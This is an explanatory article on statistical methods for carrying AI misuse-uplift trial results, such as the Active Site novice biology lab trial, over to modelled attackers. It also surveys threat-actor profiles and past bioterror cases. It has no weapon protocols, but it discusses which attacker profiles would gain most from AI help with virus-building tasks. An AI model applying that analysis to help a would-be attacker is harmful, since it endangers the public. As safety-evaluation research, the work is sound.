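# Estimating AI misuse uplift for attackers unlike any trial participant

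## What it takes to apply an uplift trial to attackers

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes a person's chance of completing a task. In AI safety, the tasks of concern are steps towards serious harm, such as producing a virus or breaking into a computer network. AI companies and governments want to know how much a given model would help someone who intended such harm. Nobody can test that on real attackers, so researchers run uplift trials. They recruit volunteers, randomly choose some to have AI access, and compare how the two groups do on a safer stand-in for the task. Analysts then apply the result to the modelled attackers, an assumed population of people who might attempt an attack. This step, which statisticians call transport, depends on positivity, the condition that every relevant kind of person among the attackers had some chance of being in the trial.

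*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of "uplift": the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. Applying a trial's result to attackers requires a comparison between people with AI access and people without it.

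### What a trial average describes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). On one task, keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded. The estimated uplift of 13.5 percentage points fell just short of statistical significance. On the core sequence of three tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, which was not a significant difference.

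Because access to the AI was assigned at random, these differences estimate the effect of access, but only for the participants, who lived around Boston, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and signed a consent form. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample for this kind of study "probably impossible".

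Differences between trial participants and attackers would not matter if AI helped everybody equally. They become a problem when a trait affects both how much a person gains from AI and whether that person enrols, as Degtiar and Rose (2021) explain in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*. A trait that changes the size of the gain is called an effect modifier. Many useful traits are not effect modifiers. For example, if steady hands add ten percentage points to a person's success rate both with and without AI, they don't change the uplift.

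An effect measured in trial participants can differ considerably from the effect in other people. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) reanalyzes an experiment in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults who had applied for them. The grants raised vocational training by an average of 337 hours among the applicants. When Huang reweighted the applicants to resemble the rest of northern Uganda on traits such as age, gender, education and assets, the estimate fell to 207 hours. Even the lower estimate doesn't account for people who lacked the initiative to fill out a grant application, because the experiment included none.

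### The quantity wanted, and two conditions for getting it

The standard notation gives each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the person would complete the task with AI access and 0 if not; Y(0) is the same for the person without access. Nobody ever observes both for one person, which is why trials compare group averages. Let S=1 mark trial participants and S=0 the modelled attackers, and let X stand for a person's covariate profile, the combination of measured traits such as laboratory experience, education and motivation. With E for an average, the trial estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=1], the mean uplift among participants. The analyst wants

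E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=0],

the mean uplift among attackers.

In medicine, the S=0 group is usually a sample of real patients whose traits appear in records. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, assume such a sample throughout their tutorial. For attackers, the profiles and the share of attackers who fit each one have to come from a threat model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes building a threat model from six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list omits motivation, so an analyst who thinks it changes uplift has to add it.

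Transport then needs two conditions. Exchangeability means that participants and attackers with the same profile have the same expected uplift. For every profile x found among attackers,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x, S=1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x, S=0].

Positivity means that every such profile had a non-zero chance of being in the trial:

Pr(S=1 | X=x) > 0.

If both hold, we can estimate the average uplift for attackers by multiplying the uplift the trial found within each profile by the share of attackers with that profile, then adding the results.

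Exchangeability in this form requires only that AI raises the success rates of attackers and of participants with the same profile by the same amount. Attackers may still succeed more often than those participants, both with AI and without it. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% among participants and a rise from 30% to 40% among attackers are both an uplift of 10 percentage points. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) shows that for such differences the profile needs to contain only the effect modifiers whose distribution differs between the two populations. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that the analyst then recovers the attackers' average gain but not their success rates, and risk assessors will often want those too.

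A trait missing from the trial is a problem only if it affects uplift. If living near Boston doesn't affect how much a language model helps, it doesn't matter that the participants all live there. Laboratory experience is much harder to dismiss. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability between participants and the target population "a strong and untestable assumption", which must be judged from knowledge of the subject.

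These transport methods account only for differences between people. They assume that the AI system, the task and the scoring are the same in both settings, which is a strong assumption when the trial's models date from mid-2025. They also assume that being in a study does not change how well people perform. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data*, treat this as a separate assumption and say it often fails in practice.

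### A combination that nobody in the trial has

Suppose two traits modify uplift. People are either novices or partly skilled, say from a practical laboratory course, and their motivation is either ordinary or extremist, meaning a wish to cause mass harm. Imagine a trial that recruits novices through open advertisements and partly skilled people through a university department that vets them. A few extremists get in among the novices. None get in among the partly skilled. The numbers below are invented, for 100 participants:

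| | Ordinary motivation | Extremist motivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 60 participants; 10% of attackers; uplift 5 points | 10 participants; 50% of attackers; uplift 10 points |
| **Partly skilled** | 30 participants; 10% of attackers; uplift 15 points | 0 participants; 30% of attackers; uplift unknown |

The trial has no partly skilled people with extremist motivation, though they make up 30% of the attackers. An analyst who compares only the range of each trait in the two populations would miss this gap, because the trial includes both novices and partly skilled people, and people of both ordinary and extremist motivation. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022) states a range rule of this kind: a trial limited to people with a body mass index over 35 cannot support conclusions about a population that lies entirely below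 35. The paper lists this rule alongside positivity, but the rule cannot replace positivity, which also requires the trial to include the combinations of traits found among the attackers.

The usual way to correct for an unrepresentative trial is to weight participants so that their mix of profiles matches the target population's. The participation score is the estimated probability that a person with a given profile comes from the trial rather than the attacker population. Each participant gets a weight of (1 − score) / score, the inverse of the odds of participation. With 100 participants and 100 modelled attackers, extremist novices have a score of 10/60, so each of the ten in the trial counts as five attackers. Partly skilled extremists have a score of 0/30, so the formula divides by zero, and no weight could help because the trial has no such participants.

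The calculation may not visibly fail, because software computes weights only for people who are in the data. If the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, the table gives an uplift of 10 points, which assumes that attackers absent from the trial gain as much as the average of the rest. Dividing by the full number of attackers gives 7 points, which assumes that AI makes no difference to them. The trial provides no evidence for either assumption.

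Weighting becomes imprecise when a cell has few participants, even if no cell is empty. In this example, ten participants, split between two arms, represent half of the attacker population. In a simulation by Dahabreh and colleagues, positivity held but enrolment depended strongly on an effect modifier. Plain weighting of 200 participants was right on average, but its variance was 4.45, compared with 0.08 for a method that fits an equation to the outcomes.

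Leaving motivation out of the profile does not solve the overlap problem. The trial includes both skill levels, so no profile has zero participants, and the weighted estimate for the table becomes 9.4 points. But that estimate now assumes exchangeability between people who share a skill level and differ in motivation. Huang defines an overlap violation by the traits that matter for the effect, whether or not anyone measured them, so collecting more data about the participants cannot fix it.

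Adding traits to a profile makes it more believable that two people who share it would gain equally, but positivity becomes harder to satisfy because fewer people share each profile. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this tension for comparisons between treated and untreated groups, and it also applies to comparisons between participants and attackers. If each of Zhang's six attributes had three levels, there would be 729 possible profiles, nearly five times the number of people in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Many of those profiles will not occur among attackers, but positivity requires the trial to include every profile that does occur and that differs from the others in a way relevant to uplift.

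### Covered and missing attackers

It helps to divide the modelled attackers into the covered, whose profiles have counterparts among trial participants, and the missing, whose profiles do not. Write p for the missing share. The average uplift among all attackers is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=0] = (1 − p) × (uplift of covered attackers) + p × (uplift of missing attackers).

This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about who gains more. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, use the same split for a trial of two ways to offer tests for sexually transmitted infections. They deleted the women from the trial's data and tried to estimate the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. The remaining data overlapped with the clinic by age but not by gender, so the researchers could work out the men's part of the clinic average from the trial but not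 the women's part.

In the table, the missing attackers' share, p, is 0.3 and the covered attackers gain 10 points on average, so the average uplift across all attackers is 7 + 0.3 × U, where U is the missing attackers' average uplift. If U is 30 points, the overall average is 16. The trial data are evidence about the covered attackers' uplift but not about U. The threat model supplies p, so a different guess about how many attackers are partly skilled extremists would change p even with no new data. An analyst who reports the covered average as the average for all attackers makes an error of p times the gap between covered and missing uplift, which here is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. Huang builds a sensitivity analysis on this product. A small missing group can cause as large an error as a large one if its uplift differs enough from the covered attackers' uplift.

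The split works for differences in success rates. Ratios, such as the roughly 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, cannot be averaged across groups by population share, so an analyst needs the underlying success rates.

In the extreme case, volunteering for a study is itself an effect modifier and no attacker would volunteer. The trial then represents no attackers, so p equals 1 and the covered term is zero. For this reason, Degtiar and Rose note that the traits used for transport cannot include one that separates the study sample from the target. An analyst who leaves such a trait out assumes that it does not alter uplift.

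### Structural gaps and chance gaps

A profile can be absent from a trial because the trial could never have enrolled such a person (a structural gap) or because it could have, but the sample was too small to include one (a chance gap). Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) draw this distinction for medical treatments in *Positivity*, calling the gaps deterministic and stochastic, and note that transport also relies on positivity.

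A larger trial can fill a gap left by chance, but not a structural gap, where recruitment never reaches the profile. If a profile makes up a share q of the people recruited, the chance that a trial of n people includes none of them is (1 − q)^n. At q = 1%, a trial of 153 people misses the profile about 21% of the time, and a trial of 500 misses it less than 1% of the time. One such participant would still not be enough, because an estimate of uplift needs people in both arms. At q = 0, a trial of any size misses the profile, and adding participants through the same recruitment only narrows the margin of error around uplift for the attackers already covered.

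Some structural gaps come from rules that organisers could change, such as the two-week cap on laboratory experience, while others come from permanent rules, such as the requirement of informed consent. Ung and colleagues observe that strict eligibility criteria make positivity failures more likely when a trial's results are applied to another population, as they are when estimating uplift for attackers.

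An empty cell in a table doesn't show whether the missing kind of case is impossible or just rare. Zivich and colleagues give a table with two yes-or-no traits in which all 15 people with one particular combination took a treatment. The data are equally consistent with such people never being able to go untreated and with 1% of them going untreated. The paper attributes the empty cell in the 1% case to bad luck, but with only 15 people the cell would be empty about 86% of the time. Telling the two possibilities apart requires knowing how people came to be in the table. For an uplift trial, that means knowing the eligibility rules, where the organisers advertised, and who would have been willing to reply.

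## Which attacker profiles the trials leave out

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best place to start looking for missing profiles because they published the eligibility rules, where they advertised, and detailed tables of who enrolled. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and released the results in February 2026.

### The Active Site trial

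Hong and colleagues wanted their trial to imitate a novice who picks up laboratory skills alone. It consisted of 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. The only training they gave was in safety and, for four hours, in using language models. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups could read online forums but could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help.

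The organisers recruited through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Of the 153 people who enrolled, 81% were undergraduates and none had a doctorate. Half came from a biological field, about a third from another science or engineering field, and the rest from the humanities or other fields. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, 84% scored 10 or less, and the average was about 5. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm of 100.

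The success rates below are shares of everyone randomised, so the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4 (−9 to 17) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 (−2 to 28) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
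| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +4 (−6 to 13) |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

The result for growing cells came closest to statistical significance (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

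The trial was too small to give much information about its main outcome, completion of the core sequence. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. Only about 6% of participants did, and they calculate that the trial therefore had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is some evidence against a very large effect on novices, but little evidence against a modest one.

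Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues later fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They present this as a prediction for new participants and new tasks. But the model assumes that new participants come from the same distribution as the original 153, so the prediction does not extend to people with more laboratory skill.

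Even within this inexperienced group, some people did much better than others. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success on the core sequence's three tasks. That calculation works only if success on one task is unrelated to success on the others. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had completed the sequence. If those two successes had been unrelated, about four of the 128 regular attenders would have managed both, but nine did. Skill, persistence or something else about these people helped them on both tasks.

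### What the tests for effect modifiers could detect

Such differences between people affect whether a trial's estimate applies to other attackers only if they change the uplift. Hong and colleagues tested whether nonverbal reasoning, prior laboratory experience or prior experience with language models changed it. They used only the results from the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. None of the tests was statistically significant.

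Participants with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, but there was no sign that they got more or less uplift from AI. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.84 times the odds of success with AI and 1.95 times the odds without it.

The result for laboratory experience is much less clear. For each additional standard deviation of experience, about five points on the survey, the estimated effect of AI on the odds of success shrank to 0.68 times its previous size. The 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so the benefit of AI could fall steeply with experience or rise moderately. Even if the true effect of AI on the odds doubled with every five points of experience, a test this imprecise would miss that change about half the time, by a standard power calculation.

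The test also compares complete novices with novices who have slightly more experience. A person three standard deviations above the average would score about 19 out of 30. Extrapolating the interval to that score gives an effect on the odds between 0.04 and 2.5 times the effect for an average participant. Even this range assumes that the trend continues unchanged among people far more experienced than almost anyone in the trial.

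Scale is a further problem, because the tests are designed to detect changes in an odds ratio, while the average uplift among attackers depends on percentage points. In the cell-growing results, AI access multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. If it did so for everybody, a person with a 5% chance of success would rise to about 9%, and a person with a 50% chance would rise to about 64%. The test would correctly find no modifier of the odds ratio, even though the second person would gain about four times as many percentage points as the first.

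### How the experience cap removes partly skilled people

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in growing mammalian cells, cloning DNA or a standard method of measuring genetic material. This rule excludes a student who spent a summer in a molecular biology laboratory, a technician who handles human cells for a living and most people partway through an experimental doctorate in biology. The organisers left these people out deliberately because they wanted to know what AI does for novices.

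The trial did include people with an academic background in biology. It left out people who combine that background with practice at the bench.

A total survey score can hide this gap. The cap applied only to three techniques, so participants could have used a pipette for years. They averaged about 2.5 out of 6 on the part of the survey about pipetting, about 0.6 on the parts about growing cells and cloning DNA, and less than 0.2 on the part about producing viruses. Two people can both total 6 points, one entirely from pipetting and the other from practice in the capped techniques. An analyst who used the total as the trait would treat them as the same profile and might conclude that the trial covers both.

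Other trials have also screened out skilled people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based trial, studied novices and reports that AI access made them 4.16 times more accurate. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2025 pilot took only employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, which compared a pre-release AI model with internet access. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Staff checked each registrant by hand against a floor and a ceiling on subject knowledge, which left 527 usable teams. The ceiling excluded experts and the floor excluded people with too little background, so the study has structural gaps at both ends.

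Organisers chose the ceiling on experience and could remove it, though with some difficulty. Active Site names PhD students as a group that future trials could study. A member of the trial team who works at METR, a research organisation, expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established task, and the work needs closer oversight (METR, 2026).

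The same post acknowledges that the trial directly tests only one threat model, the novice working in a laboratory. Its author still finds the results useful for thinking about other threats, partly because AI models' benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across subjects. That correlation is a reason to expect a model that is good at one subject to be good at another, but it is not evidence that a novice and a graduate student would gain equally from the same model.

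### The attackers that developers describe

Most large AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities would make the company add safeguards. Some also describe the attackers the company is worried about. Zhang collected every such description from twelve developers' frameworks as of April 2026.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, companies' descriptions of attackers start at a low level of skill. Amazon describes a "non-subject matter expert" and the Emirati company G42 someone with "only introductory biology experience". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. At the upper end, Microsoft includes people with PhD-level education in a related field, Anthropic includes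 moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Meta includes well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe attackers in this area.

The Active Site trial leaves out the upper end of this range and covers the lower end only partly. Only 22 of its 153 participants had finished a bachelor's or master's degree. A biology graduate would count as a novice in OpenAI's framework because they have a basic relevant technical background. But many biology graduates have more than two weeks of practice in at least one of the three capped techniques. An analyst who reads "novice uplift" in a trial report and "novice" in a safety framework could easily assume that both terms refer to the same people.

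None of the descriptions Zhang quotes includes an estimate of what share of attackers fit it, so an analyst cannot calculate p, the share of attackers the trials leave out, and has to supply it by judgment. The frameworks are also imprecise about risk thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that these thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached.

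Zhang's taxonomy is meant to make the descriptions more exact. It divides each of six attributes into four or five tiers, giving 29 tiers in total and 12,500 possible combinations. For instance, the five tiers of prior domain knowledge are people who know nothing relevant, people who understand the concepts and can follow a protocol, people who can plan an approach, people who can carry out and troubleshoot the work independently, and innovators with an intuitive mastery of the field. The tiers draw partly on research into weapons programmes, which distinguishes novices from "sub-experts" who have advanced training in a discipline but no practical experience of weapons work.

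One of the taxonomy's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who has graduate training in microbiology, works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, has under $1,000 to spend and has pursued the goal for months. Zhang suggests that a trial aimed at this profile should recruit people with real expertise, such as doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, and should test AI's help with planning more than its supply of facts. The Active Site trial could not have enrolled such a person if their graduate work involved more than two weeks of any capped technique. Like the frameworks, the taxonomy describes possible attackers without estimating how common each kind is.

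### The training and motives of past attackers

Few people have carried out biological attacks, so past cases can help identify attacker profiles to include in a threat model, but there are too few to estimate reliably what share of attackers fits each profile. The people in four well-known cases varied widely.

In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, as part of a plan to influence a county election. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services helped lead the attack. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected an apocalyptic war, put Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student at Kyoto University, in charge of its biological weapons programme. The programme caused no known deaths, although the cult later killed people with a chemical weapon. In 1996 a laboratory technician at a Dallas hospital made twelve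 colleagues ill, apparently for personal reasons.

The deadliest of the four cases was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who had worked at the US Army's biodefence institute for nearly three decades. Investigators suggested that he feared for the future of a vaccine programme he worked on. Ivins died in 2008 before he could be tried, and a National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

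Each case involved someone with clinical or laboratory training, but only Ivins was a leading specialist in the agent used. The nurse might have met Active Site's entry rules, but Endo and Ivins almost certainly would not have. The motives were political, religious, personal and perhaps professional, so a threat model that includes only ideological extremists would have missed some of these people.

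These cases probably overstate how much training attackers have, because untrained people who tried and gave up mostly left no record. All four cases also predate capable AI. If AI lets untrained people get further, more of them may try, and the mix of future attackers will then depend partly on the uplift the analyst is trying to estimate.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic's misuse monitoring flagged worrying biological research by Claude users, all of them scientists. The cases show that people well above the trial's experience cap already use AI for this kind of work. They don't show that any of the scientists intended harm, and scientists are more likely than other people to ask an AI system detailed questions about biology.

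### Comparing the trial with the modelled attackers

The table below compares the trial with a population of attackers assembled from the frameworks, the taxonomy and the historical cases. A different threat model would change the third column and possibly the fourth.

| Trait | Range in the trial | Range among modelled attackers | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the relevant techniques | None to two weeks | None to many years | Structural above two weeks |
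| Education | High school to master's degree | Introductory biology to doctorate | Structural for most experimental biologists with doctorates; chance for people with doctorates in other fields |
| Skill with AI | Varied, plus four hours of training | Ordinary chatbot use to retraining a model | Chance for skilled people; structural for using their own tools |
| Group size | One person | One person to an institution of 100 or more | Structural |
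| Equipment and materials | Supplied to everyone | Public resources only to purpose-built facilities | Structural at both ends |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Under a day to more than six months | Structural |
| Motivation | Not measured | Political, religious, personal, financial | Unknown |

Whether the trials miss an attacker profile by chance or by rule can depend on a combination of traits, such as education and field. No rule excluded people with doctorates, so a historian with a doctorate is missing only by chance, but a molecular biologist with a doctorate would almost always exceed the experience cap.

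The rows for group size, equipment and time differ from the others because the organisers set these conditions for everyone. Whoever they recruited, no participant in this trial could have worked in a team or spent a year on the task. For these rows, the analyst has to either argue that the condition doesn't change uplift or run a different trial.

Attackers can spend much longer preparing than trial participants do. Zhang cites a study of terrorism cases in the United States, 272 of which had usable dates. About half of those involved more than 95 days of preparation and a quarter more than 285 days, compared with eight weeks in the trial. The cases cover terrorism of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to biological attacks. It is also uncertain whether the extra months would increase or reduce uplift, because they could give attackers more chances to use AI or more time to manage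 without it.

Some attackers have less equipment than the participants did. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, and Hong and colleagues note that the trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up the infrastructure. The estimate therefore doesn't measure whether AI helps with those steps for any attacker profile, including novices. Motivation is harder to account for, because paid volunteers may differ from committed attackers in ways that no entry survey can record.

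### Why partly skilled attackers may matter most

Of all these gaps, the two-week cap may distort an estimate of uplift the most. If a task has a threshold of difficulty, AI changes the outcome only for people close enough to it to fail without AI and succeed with it. AI access makes no difference to people far below the threshold, who fail either way, or far above it, who succeed either way.

The effect is stronger when a task has several steps and one failure ruins the whole attempt. Take a task with five steps, where success on each step is independent of the others, and let AI add ten percentage points to the chance of success on every step. These numbers are invented:

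| | Chance per step, without and with AI | Chance of finishing, without and with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% and 40% | 0.2% and 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| Partly skilled | 70% and 80% | 16.8% and 32.8% | 16.0 points |

AI helps a novice and a partly skilled person equally on each step, but it raises the partly skilled person's chance of completing the whole task by about twenty times as many percentage points. To give the novice the same uplift on the whole task, AI would have to raise their chance of success on every step from 30% to nearly 70%.

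If 90% of attackers are novices and 10% are partly skilled (p = 0.1), the average uplift among all attackers is 2.3 points, and the partly skilled account for more than two thirds of it. A trial that enrolled only novices would measure an uplift of 0.8 points.

Skill could also help people use AI better. Hong and colleagues suggest that experienced users ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong, while novices may lack the knowledge to do either. This would have mattered in their trial, where the AI models often gave participants incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

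There are also good arguments that more skilled attackers would gain less from AI. People who already know a subject have less to learn, and Zhang's radicalised researcher would get little basic knowledge from AI. The trial provides weak evidence for this too, since it estimated a smaller effect on the odds of success among participants with more laboratory experience. A smaller effect on the odds can still mean a larger gain in percentage points for someone near the threshold, but the gain must shrink at some level of skill because nobody can exceed a 100% chance of success.

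Researchers disagree more basically about how difficult a real attack would be. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. If so, novices may be the people closest to the threshold, and the trial covers many of the attackers who matter. If a real attack is harder than the trial's tasks, for instance because attackers must also find their own materials and equipment, the people closest to the threshold are more skilled than anyone the trial could enrol. The Active Site results cannot settle this because they show how novices performed on the trial's tasks, not how difficult those tasks are compared with an attack.

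## Whether volunteers can stand in for motivated attackers

Hong and colleagues did not measure what drove their participants, so motivation remains an unknown when comparing the trial with modelled attackers. Motivation includes both a person's aim, such as earning a wage or killing many people, and their commitment, meaning how much time and money they will spend and how much danger they will accept to reach it. Volunteers vary in commitment, and some attackers want money, as paid volunteers do. But the absence of any intention to cause mass harm is a structural gap in volunteer trials, which neither a larger sample nor a better questionnaire would fill.

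### Why trials cannot enrol people who intend harm

An ethics board approved the Active Site trial before it began, and every participant gave written consent. The organisers excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety or study rules. No board would knowingly let a trial teach laboratory skills to someone planning an attack, and organisers who discovered such a plan would have to remove the person. Attackers also have good reason to stay away, since the trial recorded participants' searches and AI conversations.

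Someone who hid their intentions could still enrol, as the extremists did in the invented example with 100 participants. But the organisers would not know which participant was an extremist, so an analyst could not use that person's results to estimate uplift for extremists. Trials also cannot test the harmful task itself, because ethical limits force researchers to use safe substitutes, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. An extremist who enrolled in the Active Site trial would have spent eight weeks trying to make a harmless virus, with little reason to care about the result beyond the pay.

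*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who run uplift trials. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with misuse by an attacker. The interviewees said the people of greatest interest for such studies are often "not directly recruitable at all". Researchers instead recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers. The interviewees were mostly American academics and independent researchers, and only one came from an AI company. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial.

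Measuring motivation better would not help, because even a perfect questionnaire would only confirm that no participant intended harm, and the trial would still have no data on people who do. Similarly, better measurement would not have shown Huang how grants affect Ugandans who lacked the initiative to apply.

### Including motivation or leaving it out

Suppose an analyst decides that the intention to cause harm changes uplift and adds it to the profile. Every modelled attacker has that intention, and for each combination of other traits x,

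Pr(S=1 | X=x, intends harm) = 0.

Every attacker is then missing, and p equals 1.

If the analyst leaves the intention out, attackers can again have counterparts in the trial. But the estimate now depends on the assumption that, for every x,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x, intends harm] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x, volunteer].

The trial provides data only on volunteers, so it cannot test whether AI would raise attackers' chance of success by the same number of percentage points. The increase could be the same even if the two groups have different success rates, but factors that raise a person's chance of success without AI will often also change how many points AI can add.

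Anyone who applies a trial average to attackers assumes, even if they don't say so, that volunteers gain as much from AI as attackers would. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which recruits, standing in for a "novice threat actor", used either an early version of the Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The report warns that the results may not carry over to other threat models. Even when applying them to novice attackers, a reader has to assume that a recruit gains as much from AI as a novice who wants a weapon.

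Researchers do not have enough evidence to say whether volunteers can stand in for motivated attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, acknowledges that uplift could depend on many user characteristics and that nobody fully understands which ones. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones, partly because most studies measure typical users, while safety researchers care about determined attackers. This is a reason to doubt that volunteers are adequate stand-ins, but it does not show whether determined people gain more or less from AI.

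### How motivation could change the gain from AI

A committed attacker would probably work for longer than a volunteer, and there is some evidence that this would raise uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, participants with AI kept improving on most benchmarks as they worked, while the scores of those without it hardly changed.

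The advantage from AI can shrink over several weeks. In the Active Site trial, the median time to pass the test of handling small volumes of liquid was about two days with AI and three without. By the end of the trial, the success rates were only 4 percentage points apart because people without AI had time to catch up. If AI mainly saves time, an attacker with months to spare has less to gain from it.

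Persistence after failure has a similar effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability a without AI and b with it, regardless of what happened before. For someone who will make up to k attempts, the uplift is

(1 − a)^k − (1 − b)^k.

The table uses invented values of 5% for a and 10% for b.

| Attempts before giving up | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
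| 5 | 23% | 41% | 18 points |
| 13 | 49% | 75% | 26 points |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

An attacker who tries 13 times gains about five times as much from AI as a volunteer who tries once, but an attacker who tries 50 times gains only slightly more than that volunteer. How much persistence changes uplift depends on how hard the task is. If even 50 attempts rarely succeed, more attempts would keep raising uplift.

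Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their mistakes. AI may speed this up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI access raised the share of answers that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, though the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67. But AI may help volunteers partly by keeping them going when they are discouraged, which would not help an attacker who was never going to stop. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that future trials measure recovery from failure separately from skills such as planning an experiment. That would help show which effect is larger.

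*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes a rule of thumb for choosing the size of a trial based on an attacker's persistence. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, they would keep going through 100 failures on average, so the group with AI should have at least about 100 people. A trial of that size has a reasonable chance of catching a success that occurs 1% of the time. But if each volunteer makes at most two attempts, as in the paper's pilot, the trial cannot show what one person would learn from 100 attempts.

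The effect of risk tolerance is harder to assess. An attacker who accepts danger might act on AI advice that a careful volunteer would stop to check. On the computer-based benchmarks, 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to perform better, which suggests that less caution could mean more uplift. But a wrong answer on a benchmark only lowers a score, while in a laboratory it can waste days of work. The models in the Active Site trial frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and a person who used these without checking them could end up worse off than someone without AI. Reckless people may also injure themselves or attract attention, which would cut an attempt short with or without AI.

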